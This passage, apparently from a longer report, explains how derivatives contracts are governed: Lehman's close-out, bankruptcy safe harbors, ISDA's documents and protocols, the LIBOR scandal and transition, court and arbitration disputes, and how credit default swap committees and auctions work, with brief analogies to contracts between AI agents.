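When Lehman's holding company filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, the group had more than 900,000 derivatives trades under more than 6,000 contracts. The day before, large dealers had held a special Sunday trading session to cancel out positions involving Lehman, but little trading took place. *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* (Fleming and Sarkar, 2014) describes what happened next.

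Lehman's counterparties terminated their contracts quickly. The holding company had guaranteed nearly all of its subsidiaries' derivatives, so its bankruptcy counted as a default on those contracts too. Lehman Brothers Special Financing, the main derivatives subsidiary in the United States, did not file for bankruptcy until 3 October, but about 80 percent of its counterparties had terminated within five weeks of the holding company's filing. By mid-November, 733,000 of the group's trades had ended.

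Agreeing on the sums took years. Only 6 percent of the contracts had reached final settlement by the end of July 2009, and the share rose to 46 percent by September 2010 and 84 percent by the end of 2012. Lehman's estate had to match its records with those of each counterparty, check the value of every trade and negotiate a total. Some counterparties did not know which Lehman company they had traded with. Because final settlement took so long, Fleming and Sarkar reject the view of some commentators that the close-out went smoothly.

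Much of the argument was about valuation. Dealers' buying and selling prices were far apart, so a counterparty that claimed its replacement cost could ask for much more than the midpoint. The Japanese bank Nomura appeared to owe Lehman $484 million before its trades ended, but then submitted a calculation under which Lehman owed it $217 million. Lehman said the swing of about $700 million came from Nomura's switch from the quotation method to the loss method.

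The thirty largest counterparties, all affiliates of thirteen big financial groups, accounted for 85 percent of the trades still unsettled in January 2011. Lehman's estate offered them a single formula based on the midpoint price at the close of a set date, plus a charge that depended on each contract's maturity and risk. A bank could use its actual replacement price instead if it proved that it had made an identical trade, on reasonable terms, on the day of the bankruptcy. Eight of the thirteen groups had settled by the time the court approved Lehman's liquidation plan in December 2011. The estate wanted a common method for calculating closing values, as SIMM provides for initial margin. But the parties already knew who would gain from each possible formula, so it would presumably have been easier to agree on one before the default.

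Counterparties that owed Lehman money had a different reason to delay. Many cities and nonprofits had swaps that had lost value for them, and terminating would have meant paying Lehman. Some counterparties neither terminated nor paid, relying on the clause that suspends payments to a defaulter. Metavante, a payments technology company, took this approach with an interest rate swap, and the bankruptcy court ruled against it in 2009. After that ruling, a party that waited too long risked losing its right to terminate.

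By March 2014, general unsecured creditors of Lehman Brothers Special Financing had recovered about 31 percent of their claims, while three smaller derivatives subsidiaries had paid theirs in full. At that 31 percent recovery rate, B's loss in the worked example would be about 28 with netting and 69 without. Netting protected Lehman's counterparties, though many waited years for whatever was left.

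### Does the protection make failures more likely?

Roe, a law professor at Harvard, argues that the American safe harbors helped cause the 2008 failures. Dealers are better placed than almost anyone else to notice that another financial firm is in trouble, but the law gives them less reason to look. Suppose A has a 10 percent chance of failing within a year, and B could avoid the loss by investigating A first. The investigation saves B an average of 6 without netting or collateral, but only 0.6 with both. If investigating costs 1, B will do it only when it lacks this protection.

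Someone else then bears the risk, as A's other creditors do in the example. For a large financial firm, those who bear it include bank depositors, insurance policyholders, investors who lend for a few weeks at a time, and the government, which may have to rescue the firm. Roe doubts that they can protect themselves by watching the firm more closely or charging it more, because few of them can judge a large derivatives portfolio. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve until 2006, had argued that dealers' scrutiny of each other worked better than government regulation. Roe replies that bankruptcy law was weakening that scrutiny.

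Roe's main example is the insurer AIG, which had sold credit default swaps covering about $400 billion of debt against equity of about $100 billion. Goldman Sachs bought protection from AIG on some $14 billion of mortgage securities. Because AIG had a top credit rating, its counterparties at first took no collateral and accepted a promise that AIG would post it if the rating or the securities fell. An ordinary creditor would find such a promise unreliable, because it often has to return collateral received in the 90 days before a firm's bankruptcy. Derivatives counterparties may keep it, which in Roe's view made it easier for Goldman to take on so much exposure to one firm. Roe acknowledges other explanations, including that Goldman did not see the danger early enough.

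The same exemption can encourage a run. If counterparties may keep whatever they collect before a bankruptcy, each has reason to demand collateral from a weakening firm before the others do. These demands drain the firm's cash and can cause the failure the counterparties fear. When they sell the collateral, its price falls, which can push other firms that hold similar assets into default.

The industry's reply is also about contagion. Dealers and regulators told Congress that a failed firm could bring down healthy ones if it left its derivatives counterparties unpaid. In the introduction's example, a dealer stands between a company and a pension fund. If the fund fails and a court freezes its swap, the dealer still has to pay the company every quarter without knowing whether the fund's side of the trade will continue. It can't safely replace the hedge, because the fund's swap might continue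 and leave it with two. A right to terminate the swap at once removes that uncertainty. Supporters can also point out that netting reduces the amount each firm stands to lose, and so reduces the risk that one failure will cause another.

Nobody has measured how much monitoring the safe harbors prevent, and Roe concedes that evidence on most of the costs and benefits is missing. Counterparties still have some incentive to monitor, since many trades are only partly collateralized. The evidence from Lehman's bankruptcy is disputed. Lehman's court-appointed examiner reported an estimate that the abrupt filing had destroyed up to $75 billion, with heavy losses on derivatives for which Lehman was owed money. Others argue that Lehman lost little on its derivatives because courts later reduced counterparties' inflated claims.

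Dealers' need to terminate and net quickly so they can replace their hedges supports some of the exemptions better than others. It doesn't explain why a dealer should keep extra collateral that it extracted in a firm's last weeks. Roe would keep some of the safe harbors and narrow the rest. For late collateral, he suggests borrowing a rule that American law already applies to loans secured on a shop's inventory. The court would ignore daily changes and ask only whether the creditor was better covered at the end of the 90 days before bankruptcy than at the start. Congress left the safe harbors alone in its 2010 financial reform, though regulators have since restricted termination rights against the largest banks.

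## How industry rules are written, adopted and changed

Legislatures decide whether netting is enforceable in a bankruptcy. ISDA's members write most of the other rules in the contract, such as how long a party has to make a late payment and how to value trades that end early. ISDA cannot impose these rules, so a new version spreads only when firms agree to use it.

### Who writes the documents

Morgan (2008), in *Market formation and Governance in International Financial Markets*, describes three classes of ISDA member:

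| Class | Typical members | 2001 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Large banks that deal in derivatives, and a few industrial companies with big financial arms, such as BP | More than 200 | 224 |
| Associate | Law firms, accounting firms and specialist financial firms | 100 | 276 |
| Subscriber | Hedge funds, smaller financial institutions, government debt offices and company treasuries | About 100 | 289 |

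Primary members made up 28 percent of ISDA's membership in 2007, but most of its leaders were from this group. Gary Gensler, then chairman of the American derivatives regulator, expected almost all primary members to count as swap dealers under new US rules, according to GlobalCapital's *Gensler Says ISDA Primary Members Likely Swap Dealers*. Dealers once held 18 of the 19 seats on ISDA's board, and BP held the other. The board changed almost beyond recognition after the financial crisis, according to *Isda chair on the swaps market's power shift*, from the trade news site Risk.net.

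Committees of people from member firms draft the rules, with help from outside lawyers. In 2007 ISDA had committees on documentation, collateral, tax, accounting and many other subjects, as well as one for users of derivatives. Anyone interested in a topic could join. But a small fund usually can't spare lawyers and traders for months of meetings the way a large dealer can, so open membership probably did not give them equal influence.

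Rauterberg and Verstein write that ISDA employs about 3,000 people in its documentation committee. This can't be a count of staff, because ISDA's entire staff was about 70 in the summer of 2008, according to a footnote in the same article. The 3,000 may include people at member firms who take part in drafting.

Sean Flanagan's 2001 study of bargaining inside ISDA traces the association to Salomon Brothers, a New York investment bank. As Morgan summarizes the study, Salomon worried about inconsistent contracts and brought in ten other institutions that were starting to sell swaps. These firms competed for clients, but as sellers they shared some interests, such as contracts that were quick to process. The clients were not among the founders, who named their group the International Swap Dealers Association. The association later changed "Dealers" to "Derivatives".

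Clients had to press ISDA to listen to them. In 2001 a hedge fund association complained about how ISDA treated end users, the firms that buy derivatives for their own needs. GlobalCapital's *Alternative Investment Group Blasts ISDA* also quotes William Miller, who represented corporate users. He was "very encouraged" by the attention ISDA had paid them at a meeting that August, but he thought ISDA was only beginning to realize that it should consider end users before it started drafting.

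Dealers and end users bargained over how the 2002 Master Agreement would value trades that end early. GlobalCapital's *Do End-Users Benefit From Entering Into ISDA Master Agreements?* reports that most end users preferred the 1992 form's quotation method, which seemed more objective, while most dealers preferred the more flexible loss method. The Asian and Russian crises of 1997 and 1998 weakened the end users' case, because dealers' quotes became unreasonable or unavailable. Some end users had the same trouble when Enron defaulted on them. ISDA intended the 2002 form's "close-out amount" as a compromise, though the non-defaulting party still chooses the method.

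### Why competitors use the same form

Lawyers call standard wording that firms reuse from contract to contract "boilerplate". In a 1997 article on its economics, Marcel Kahan and Michael Klausner distinguish two kinds of benefit from using the same wording as other firms. Learning benefits come from past use. Lawyers already know an old clause, other firms have found its mistakes, and courts may have ruled on what it means. A firm keeps most of these benefits even if everyone else abandons the clause. Network benefits depend on other firms continuing to use it. If a court settles an ambiguity next year, every firm with the same wording learns how its own contracts are likely to be read, without paying for the lawsuit.

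Firms save money by sharing the legal opinions that ISDA commissions on netting. Suppose a set of opinions costs $1 million. If 1,000 firms split the cost, each pays $1,000, while a firm with its own contract would pay the full $1 million for opinions on its wording. FTF News' *what is isda* notes that only ISDA members are entitled to these opinions, so a firm that uses ISDA's standard contract without joining misses part of the benefit.

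Another reason dealers want identical terms is that their swaps often offset each other. The dealer in the introduction, for example, has opposite swaps with a company and a pension fund. If a court let the fund suspend its payments under one contract but made the dealer keep paying under the other, the dealer could lose many years' profit. *The Limits of Private Ordering Within Modern Financial Markets* (Awrey, 2014) calls this kind of mismatch basis risk. Using the same form for both swaps removes much of it, and a dealer that needs less protection against it can offer its clients better prices.

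### How a poor term survives

The same benefits can keep firms using a worse form. Suppose a form's value to a firm is its quality plus 0.1 for every other firm that uses it. The old form has a quality of 2 and the new one a quality of 5. With 100 other firms on the old form, a firm gets 12 by staying and 5 by switching alone. If all the firms switched together, each would get 15. A firm gains by switching only once more than 35 of the other 100 have switched, so no firm wants to switch early.

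*The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (2017), by Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott, describes a more extreme case, in which lawyers may copy a clause for so long that nobody can explain its purpose. The main example is the *pari passu* clause in government bonds, which promises that the bonds will rank equally with the borrower's other debt. Lawyers kept including it although they disagreed about what it required of a country, which cannot go through an ordinary bankruptcy. In 2012 American courts ruled that Argentina's version barred the country from paying the bondholders who had accepted reduced terms unless it also paid those who had refused. Few people who had copied the clause expected this effect.

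Even a clause that lawyers understand can be slow to change. In a study Awrey describes, Choi and Gulati examined government bonds issued between 1994 and 2003. Many could be restructured only if every bondholder agreed, so a single investor could block a deal. Issuers moved toward majority voting only after Ecuador and Uruguay had found a way around the unanimity rule, and the change was slow and uneven. Awrey treats this as evidence of lock-in but notes that a borrower might instead choose unanimity deliberately, to signal that it does not expect to restructure.

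ISDA can revise its forms, an advantage over bond lawyers who each copy the last deal. Still, neither the 1992 nor the 2002 edition limited how long a party could suspend payments to a defaulter. Some judges had favored a shorter right, but ISDA argued in court for an essentially unlimited one. Rauterberg and Verstein write that courts later agreed with ISDA, which still considered an amendment that might reverse its own position. They compare this exchange to one between a legislature and the courts.

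A judge can give the terms of a private standard a meaning that its drafters did not intend. Braithwaite, in *Standard Form Contracts as Transnational Law*, studied English rulings on derivatives and found that they need not undermine the form and may even reinforce the practices behind it. This is especially true where some of the form's users do not belong to ISDA, since they have no vote there but can ask a court what the contract means.

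Lock-in also keeps related markets on separate contracts. Securities lending and "repo" trades, in which firms borrow cash against securities, use master agreements from other associations. *Isda’s ‘master’ master agreement courts controversy*, also from Risk.net, reports widespread skepticism about a proposal to put these trades and derivatives under a single agreement, even though that could make them more efficient.

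### Amending thousands of contracts at once

A new form applies only to the firms that sign it. Amending older contracts one by one would mean a separate negotiation for each pair of firms, so ISDA uses protocols. An ISDA protocol is a standard amendment that changes the contracts between every two parties that have both signed up to it. It works in four steps:

1. ISDA drafts the amendment with its members and publishes the text. Firms cannot negotiate changes to it.
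2. A firm that accepts the text sends ISDA an adherence letter. It doesn't need to write to any of its counterparties.
3. ISDA publishes the names of the firms that have adhered, so each can see which of its counterparties are on the list.
4. When both parties to a contract have adhered, the amendment applies to that contract from the date the protocol sets, without another signature.

If *n* firms adhere, they form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 2,000 firms form 1,999,000. Most pairs have no contract to amend, but even if only 1 percent do, 2,000 adherence letters replace about 20,000 separate amendments.

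Rauterberg and Verstein liken protocols to changes in the corporate law of Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated. When the state's legislature or courts change a default rule, they in effect rewrite the governing documents of existing companies. The comparison holds for speed and scale, but unlike a protocol, a change in Delaware law doesn't need each company's signature.

The requirement that both parties adhere makes it safer to go first. Suppose two firms would each get 3 if both adopted a new term and 1 if neither did. If one could adopt the term alone, it would bear the cost of the change without the benefit and get 0. This is an assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate if it expects the other to. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma in the introduction, neither firm can gain by exploiting the other's cooperation, but each may wait for the other to go first.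 Under a protocol, a firm that signs alone still gets 1, less the cost of the paperwork, because its contract stays as it was. If the other firm signs too, it gets 3.

A dealer that has hedged one client's swap with another's may want to know whether both clients will adhere to a protocol before it does so itself. Suppose the protocol changes how parties calculate the moving rate, and the new method gives a result 0.05 percentage points lower. If the pension fund adheres and the company does not, the dealer's two $10 million swaps no longer match. The difference is $5,000 a year, as much as the dealer earns on the pair.

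Some firms have good reason to refuse an amendment. An amendment that makes an existing swap worth $50,000 more to one side makes it worth $50,000 less to the other, which has no reason to sign unless it gains elsewhere. If that firm doesn't sign, its contracts stay as they are. The other side can then offer it separate terms, leave the contract alone, or refuse to do new trades with it.

Dealers can use that last option to pressure clients. In 2009 ISDA issued the Big Bang Protocol, which introduced standard auctions to settle credit default swaps and set up Determinations Committees to rule on whether a borrower had defaulted. Awrey recounts that the law firm Ropes & Gray predicted dealers would probably require clients to accept these terms in all future trades. Firms that did not adhere to the protocol could not opt in to the auctions for their existing trades. Firms could legally refuse,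 but those that wanted to keep trading credit default swaps had little real choice.

AI developers could use a protocol like ISDA's to update the rules their agents share without negotiating separately with every other developer. This is an inference from how protocols work; ISDA does not propose it. It would require a list of identifiable principals and an existing contract between each pair for the protocol to amend. Two agents meeting for the first time would not have such a contract.

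### A deadline for foreign exchange

A common deadline can help when firms are waiting for one another to adopt new rules. Foreign exchange traders use ISDA definitions from 1998, which cover, for example, what to do if nobody publishes an exchange rate on the day a trade settles. The market is due to switch to new definitions in 2027, when SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment instructions and trade confirmations, stops supporting the old ones. *ISDA urges firms to prepare for 2027 FX definitions switch* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that ISDA has told firms to coordinate their legal, operations and technology teams.

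A bank's lawyers could accept the new definitions while its software still labeled every trade with the old ones. The bank's records would then not match its contracts, and perhaps not its counterparty's records either. The deadline also gives each bank reason to expect the others to switch, because using the 1998 definitions will become less convenient for all of them at once.

### LIBOR

The moving rate in most swaps used to be LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate. The British Bankers' Association created it in 1986 to measure what large banks paid to borrow from each other. Awrey cites estimates that $165 trillion to $230 trillion of interest rate swaps used it, along with about $10 trillion of large corporate loans. Each new LIBOR contract made the rate more attractive for the next, because a firm could hedge a LIBOR loan exactly with a LIBOR swap.

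The association published 150 rates, one for each combination of 10 currencies and 15 loan periods. Every business day, each bank on a panel of 8 to 18 estimated the rate at which it could borrow just before 11 a.m. The association's agent discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest. The banks did not have to show that they had borrowed at the rates they submitted, and for some currencies and periods there were few real loans to compare them with.

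Discarding extreme answers did not prevent manipulation. Suppose eight banks submit 4.00, 4.01, 4.02 and so on up to 4.07 percent. The two highest and two lowest are discarded, and the average of the rest is 4.035. If the bank that submitted 4.05 submits 3.95 instead, its answer is discarded, but 4.01 now counts, and the average falls by one hundredth of a percentage point to 4.025. A bank that owes the moving rate on $10 billion of swaps would save $250,000 over three months from that change.

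Panel banks had large positions of this kind. One Barclays trader calculated that a rate 0.02 percentage points lower the next day would cost the bank $618,750. The economists Connan Snider and Thomas Youle estimated that a bank with a net exposure of $540 billion could gain about $337 million in a quarter by moving the rate a quarter of a percentage point.

In June 2012 Barclays settled with American and British authorities, who had found that it tried hundreds of times to manipulate LIBOR and a similar euro rate between 2005 and 2009. Some attempts were meant to increase trading profits, and some were made with other banks. During the financial crisis Barclays also submitted rates that were too low, because accurate ones might have suggested it was having trouble borrowing. It paid £59.5 million and $360 million. UBS settled for $1.5 billion that December, and by August 2014 total fines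 on the firms involved had passed $6.3 billion.

The British Bankers' Association was badly placed to stop this, because panel banks dominated its board. In 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* published evidence that some banks were understating their borrowing costs. The association consulted the panel banks and reported that they considered LIBOR fundamentally robust. It also considered delaying publication of each bank's submissions, so that a bank could report high borrowing costs without alarming the market. It did not adopt the idea, but the British government did in 2012, setting the delay at three months. Rauterberg and Verstein use this example to argue that a rule can work the same way whether a government or a private body makes it. The example also shows that a private body may not make a good rule even when it has the power to do so.

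Britain brought LIBOR under public regulation and replaced the association with an independent administrator, which had to check submissions against real transactions. But banks had largely stopped making the loans whose interest rates LIBOR was supposed to measure. In 2017 the British regulator announced that it would not compel banks to submit rates after 2021, so the market had to find a replacement.

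Existing swaps had a poor backup if LIBOR disappeared. The standard terms generally required the parties to ask major banks for quotes, which the banks had no duty to provide. In October 2020, ISDA published its IBOR Fallbacks Protocol for existing trades and matching terms for new ones. Under both, contracts would switch to a rate based on actual overnight loans when LIBOR ended. For dollars this was SOFR, the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US government debt.

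SOFR is usually lower than LIBOR was, because lending against government debt carries less risk. Switching to it without an adjustment would have taken money from every party that received the moving rate. The protocol therefore adds a fixed amount to SOFR, the median difference between the two rates over five years. For three-month dollar LIBOR this was 0.26161 percentage points, or about $26,000 a year on a $10 million swap. Nobody could know in advance whether this would match the difference had LIBOR continued, but every firm that adhered to the protocol accepted the same formula.

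More than 12,000 firms and funds had adhered to the protocol by the time it took effect in January 2021, and they could form up to 72 million pairs. The protocol could not amend a contract if one party refused to adhere, and it did not amend most bonds or household mortgages. To change the interest rate on a typical American bond, the issuer needs the consent of every bondholder, and it may not know who they all are.

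Legislatures dealt with many of these contracts. New York passed a law in April 2021, and Congress followed with the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act in March 2022. If a contract under American law had no workable replacement for dollar LIBOR, the federal act substituted a rate based on SOFR and protected the parties from lawsuits over the change. Britain let the administrator publish a "synthetic" LIBOR for some contracts, calculated from the new rates without estimates from banks, and passed a law to confirm that references to LIBOR in existing contracts included it. The last synthetic rates ended in September 2024.

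### Whether common rules entrench powerful firms

American regulators received a warning as early as 1996 that banks could manipulate LIBOR, yet nobody seriously challenged it before the scandal. Awrey argues that this is a general problem with successful private rules. Competition should encourage firms to offer better rules, but three obstacles protect the existing ones.

A firm that designs a better benchmark or contract may fail to attract enough users, and if it succeeds, competitors can copy the design for free. Even if a better standard exists, firms have to move their old trades to it or accept a mismatch between old and new. ISDA's protocols could make that move easier, but a protocol for leaving an ISDA standard would need support from ISDA and its dealers. The largest dealers also have more power than their clients. In June 2010, the fourteen largest were party to about 82 percent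 of all OTC derivatives by notional amount. Clients need these dealers in order to trade, so the dealers can insist on the documents they prefer.

Awrey calls these dealers the "core" of the market and their clients, such as investors and corporate borrowers, the "periphery". The danger is greatest where the core also interprets and enforces the rules. Awrey compares such firms to referees who are allowed to bet on the games they officiate. In April 2014, nine of the sixteen largest dealers sat on both the dollar LIBOR panel and ISDA's Determinations Committee for the Americas.

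Some of the people affected, such as a failed firm's other creditors, are not in the market. They could object when their legislature considers a netting law, but Morgan found that they rarely do, because governments treat the subject as technical and may put the change in an appendix to a finance bill.

Standardization still benefits smaller firms. A company with three swaps could not afford to have lawyers in every relevant country test a contract of its own. With the common form, it can compare offers from several dealers without comparing their legal terms, and it can hire any of the many lawyers who know the form. GlobalCapital's *Do End-Users Benefit From Entering ISDA Master Agreements?* reports that some end users considered the agreement dealer-oriented and preferred to negotiate their own contracts or rely on individual confirmations, but it concludes that most end users, like most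 dealers, are usually better off with a master agreement. Awrey also accepts that standard terms lower costs and make trading easier.

A small firm can therefore gain from a standard form and still have little influence over its terms. That gain is relative to having no standard, whereas Awrey compares the existing standard with a better one that never emerges. Awrey would keep the private rules but add public oversight, and mostly supports the British changes to LIBOR. LIBOR's new administrator had to set up an oversight committee that included the benchmark's users and at least two independent directors, as well as the panel banks.

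## How disputes are decided

Two firms can sign the same ISDA form and still disagree about what a swap is worth, what a clause means, or whether a borrower has defaulted. They usually negotiate over values, and the contract has a procedure if they can't agree. If they disagree about what a clause means, they may need a court or an arbitrator. A borrower's default can affect thousands of credit default swaps at once, so panels of market firms have ruled on defaults for everyone since 2009.

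### Why few disputes reach court

Firms that exchange collateral every day have many chances to disagree about how much is due. ISDA's credit support annex keeps a disagreement from blocking the whole payment. If A asks for $1 million and B calculates $700,000, B hands over the $700,000 while they discuss the rest. If they still can't agree, the party in charge of the valuation asks four dealers for mid-market quotes on the disputed trades and uses the average.

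Biggins, in *'Targeted Touchdown' and 'Partial Liftoff'*, reports that litigation over OTC derivatives has traditionally been rare for a market of this size, which had a notional amount of $648 trillion at the end of 2011. Annelise Riles, a legal scholar who did fieldwork at a Japanese bank, offers one explanation. The bank's collateral documents included a formal route to court, but its traders and back-office staff preferred to talk to the other side and settle on a collateral payment. Collateral, which Riles calls a "self help mechanism", leaves the party holding it with little need to go to court.

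ISDA also tries to limit legal surprises. In its guidance, it encourages parties to choose English or New York law, because the industry considers the courts there friendly to derivatives. Its legal opinions and model statutes also settle many questions in advance. These methods work less well in a crisis. Lehman sued JPMorgan Chase, alleging that the bank had illegally taken $8.6 billion of collateral in the days before Lehman's bankruptcy. An insolvency can also bring in courts that the parties never chose.

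When a lawsuit matters to the whole market, ISDA often submits arguments to the court. The law professor Anna Gelpern, whom Biggins cites, observes that ISDA has typically sided with its members against regulators and bankruptcy trustees. Judges do not always agree with ISDA. In 2008, despite a brief from ISDA, a federal court in New York found that investment funds had used swaps to avoid disclosing their interest in the railroad company CSX.

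### The right to stop paying

Section 2(a)(iii) lets a party suspend payments to a defaulter. This protects a solvent firm from having to pay a counterparty that may be unable to pay in return, but it can also help a firm that has simply lost money on its swap.

The company in the introduction pays a fixed 4 percent on $10 million. If the market rate falls to 1 percent, the company owes its bank a net $300,000 a year. If the bank then fails with three years left, terminating the swap would cost the company almost $900,000. If the company withholds its payments instead, it pays nothing for now, and it can terminate and claim the gain if rates rise above 4 percent.

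In October 2008, Metavante, a payments technology company, would have owed Lehman a substantial sum if it had terminated their swap, so it kept the swap, stopped paying and bought a replacement from another firm. *Lehman Bankruptcy Court Holds ISDA Swap Counterparty in Violation of Automatic Stay* (Ellenberg, 2009) describes the ruling that followed in September 2009.

Judge James Peck held that the American safe harbors protect a party that terminates and nets its swaps, but not one that leaves a swap in place and withholds payment. Ordinary bankruptcy law therefore applied and barred Metavante from using a clause that changed its obligations because of Lehman's bankruptcy. Goodwin's *Lehman Bankruptcy Court Declares "Bankruptcy Default" Under Swap Agreement To Be Unenforceable* (2009) quotes Peck calling the swap a "garden variety executory contract", meaning an ordinary contract that both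 sides still had to perform.

Peck ordered Metavante to pay more than $6 million, including interest for late payment. He also held that Metavante, by waiting a year, had lost its right to terminate. Congress created the safe harbors to stop one failure from quickly causing others, and that danger fades with time. Metavante appealed but then settled, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

English courts reached the opposite result on withholding. Firth Rixson, which makes metal parts for aircraft engines, had two swaps with Lehman Brothers International (Europe), one on £95 million and the other on $650 million. Because it paid fixed rates, it owed Lehman money as market rates fell. It neither terminated the swaps nor paid, and by the time they ended in December 2010 it had withheld £8.1 million and $53.6 million.

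Lehman's administrators, who ran the company during its insolvency, argued that Firth Rixson could withhold payment only for a reasonable time or until the swaps ended. Mr Justice Briggs rejected this in 2010 and held that any suspended debt disappeared once a swap had run its full term. ISDA intervened in the appeal because it thought the debt should survive. The Court of Appeal held in *Lomas and Others v JFB Firth Rixson Inc. and Others* (2012) that the debt does not disappear or fall due just because time passes. Firth Rixson would have to pay only if Lehman's default ended. ISDA (2012) said the judgment confirmed its position on all significant issues.

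| | Metavante, New York | Firth Rixson, England |
|---|---|---|
| ISDA form | 1992 | 1992 for the sterling swap, 2002 for the dollar swap |
| What the firm did | Stopped paying without terminating | Stopped paying without terminating |
| Amount in dispute | More than $6 million | £8.1 million and $53.6 million |
| Could it withhold payment? | No | Yes, while Lehman's default continued |
| Effect of insolvency law | Prevented the firm from using the clause | Left the clause in force |

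The clause was the same in every contract, but insolvency law differed between countries. England also has a rule against terms that strip a company of assets because it has become insolvent, but the Court of Appeal held that section 2(a)(iii) did not break it. The two cases suggest that the principals of two AI agents could sign one standard contract and owe different things in different countries.

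Lehman's European company eventually paid all its creditors in full and had assets left over, so its administrators planned to return it to its directors. In *Alison Grant & Ors v FR Acquisitions Corporation (Europe) Ltd & Anor*, Hildyard (2022) ruled that this return would end the default and that Firth Rixson would then have to pay. The judge thought Firth Rixson had probably expected the company to be dissolved. The debt would have ended in 2010 under Briggs's reading, but it continued to exist under the interpretation that ISDA had supported. Hildyard (2025), in *Lehman Brothers International (Europe) ((in Administration))*, notes that the parties settled shortly before an appeal.

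The British Treasury worried that counterparties who neither paid nor terminated would delay the winding-up of a large bank. In late 2009 it called on ISDA to resolve the uncertainty and made clear that the Treasury could write its own rules, according to GlobalCapital's *ISDA Preps Master Agreement Amendments*. ISDA considered a limit of 90 or 180 days, after which the solvent party would have to close out its trades. By 2014 ISDA had published an optional amendment letting two parties set a time limit. Contracts without the amendment still have no time limit under English law.

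### Arbitration

Parties can also choose arbitration, in which private judges decide the dispute. ISDA published a guide with model arbitration clauses in 2013 and expanded it in 2018. The main advantage of arbitration is enforcement abroad. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, a treaty that requires their courts to recognize foreign arbitration awards, with limited exceptions. A judgment from an English or New York court may be harder to enforce in some of those countries.

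P.R.I.M.E. Finance (Panel of Recognized International Market Experts in Finance) is a specialist body that arbitrates and mediates financial disputes. It opened in The Hague in January 2012 with ISDA's support. Under the London version of its model clause, three arbitrators decide the dispute, and the parties give up the right to appeal on a point of law. A Swiss version works with both the 1992 and 2002 Master Agreements.

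Arbitrators usually work in private, and their award binds only the parties. Two panels could read section 2(a)(iii) in opposite ways without other firms finding out, whereas the published judgment in *Lomas* showed every firm with an English-law contract how the section would apply. Arbitration also still depends on courts. Biggins expects P.R.I.M.E. Finance can keep some disputes away from judges but doubts it can avoid courts altogether, since a party may challenge the procedure itself.

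### Why credit default swaps need one ruling

In 2001 Argentina persuaded bondholders to exchange their bonds for new debt. Eternity Global Master Fund, which had bought credit default swaps from JPMorgan, argued that the exchange triggered payment because Argentina had economically coerced the bondholders. JPMorgan considered the exchange voluntary and refused to pay. Courts in New York found ISDA's 1999 definition of a restructuring ambiguous. ISDA rewrote the definition in 2003 so that a voluntary exchange would not normally count as a restructuring.

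A lawsuit of this kind settles only one contract. Suppose a dealer has sold $10 million of protection on the airline from the introduction and bought the same protection from a hedge fund. If one court finds that the airline defaulted and another finds that it didn't, the dealer may owe $6 million on the swap it sold and collect nothing on the one it bought. A clearing house would face the same risk across its whole portfolio. ISDA's chief executive, O'Malia (2025), argues in *Strengthening DC Governance* that firms could not clear credit default swaps without a single ruling for the market.

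The Determinations Committees supply that ruling. There are five, covering the Americas, Europe with the Middle East and Africa, Japan, the rest of Asia, and Australia with New Zealand. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *DC Rules* (2025) date from September 2018, with amendments in 2020 and July 2025. A case goes through these steps:

1. **Question.** A firm that trades credit default swaps asks whether a credit event, such as a missed payment, has occurred. Since October 2009 it has been able to ask without publicly giving its name. The committees' secretary passes the question to the members.
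2. **Eligibility.** The committee decides whether to take the question. The event must normally have happened within 60 days before the request. Since 2012 the committee has had to accept questions from qualifying clearing houses about borrowers whose swaps they clear, and can dismiss them only in limited circumstances.
3. **Evidence.** The committee needs public information, such as a court filing, a statement from the borrower or reports from two recognized news sources.
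4. **Vote.** Members discuss the evidence in private and then vote. A supermajority of 80 percent decides whether a credit event has occurred. The secretary publishes each firm's vote.
5. **External review.** If neither answer gets 80 percent, three outside experts consider the case.
6. **Auction.** If there has been a credit event, the committee decides whether to hold an auction to set the payout.

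The rules of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees provide for 15 voting seats, ten for dealers and five for investment firms. Firms qualify partly by how much they trade. In a July 2025 vote, the committees listed only eleven voting members: eight banks and the investment firms Citadel, PIMCO and Elliott. Clearing houses may attend as observers.

With eleven members, nine votes settle a question, so three dissenters can force a review. They cannot decide the outcome alone, because an 8–3 majority is 73 percent, and overturning a majority above 60 percent requires all three reviewers to disagree with it. After a 6–5 split, two of the three reviewers are enough.

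### How an auction sets the payout

Credit default swaps once generally required the buyer of protection to hand over a defaulted bond in exchange for its full face value. When the car-parts maker Delphi went bankrupt in 2005, far more protection was outstanding than there were bonds. Buyers rushed to get bonds to deliver and pushed up the price. An auction avoids this by setting the same payout for every swap, so not every buyer has to find a bond.

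It begins with dealers quoting prices at which they would buy or sell the borrower's bonds. In a simplified example, five dealers quote these prices, in cents on the dollar, for the defaulted airline:

| Dealer | Would buy at | Would sell at |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38.5 | 40.5 |
| B | 39 | 41 |
| C | 39.5 | 41.5 |
| D | 40 | 42 |
| E | 41 | 43 |

The administrators match the highest buying price with the lowest selling price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. They discard the first pair, 41 and 40.5, because its buying price is above its selling price. They then take the half of the remaining pairs whose prices are closest together, 40 with 41 and 39.5 with 41.5, and average them to get a provisional price of 40.5.

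Firms with swaps on the airline also say whether they want to buy or sell its bonds. Suppose they want to sell $100 million more than they want to buy. Dealers and investors bid for that $100 million, and the administrators accept the highest bids first. If the last bid they need is 40 cents on the dollar, everyone trades at that price, and the swaps pay the other 60 cents. An investor with $10 million of bonds collects $6 million from the swap and can sell the bonds for $4 million, so the protection covers the whole loss.

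The process discourages false quotes. Because more bonds are for sale than buyers want, dealer E's high bid could have inflated the provisional price, so E pays a penalty. The rules also limit how far the final price can rise above the provisional one. But a firm with a large swap position may still bid in the auction, even though it has an interest in the final price.

### Greece

In 2012, European leaders wanted Greece's private bondholders to exchange their bonds at a large loss. They wanted the exchange to be voluntary so that it wouldn't trigger credit default swaps. That February, Greece passed a law allowing a two-thirds majority of voting bondholders to bind the rest.

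Firms asked the European committee whether a credit event had already occurred. They pointed to a separate exchange that protected the European Central Bank's Greek bonds from losses, and to Greece's announced agreement with private creditors. On 1 March the committee unanimously answered no. Critics wondered whether protection on a government's debt was worth anything if losses this large did not trigger it.

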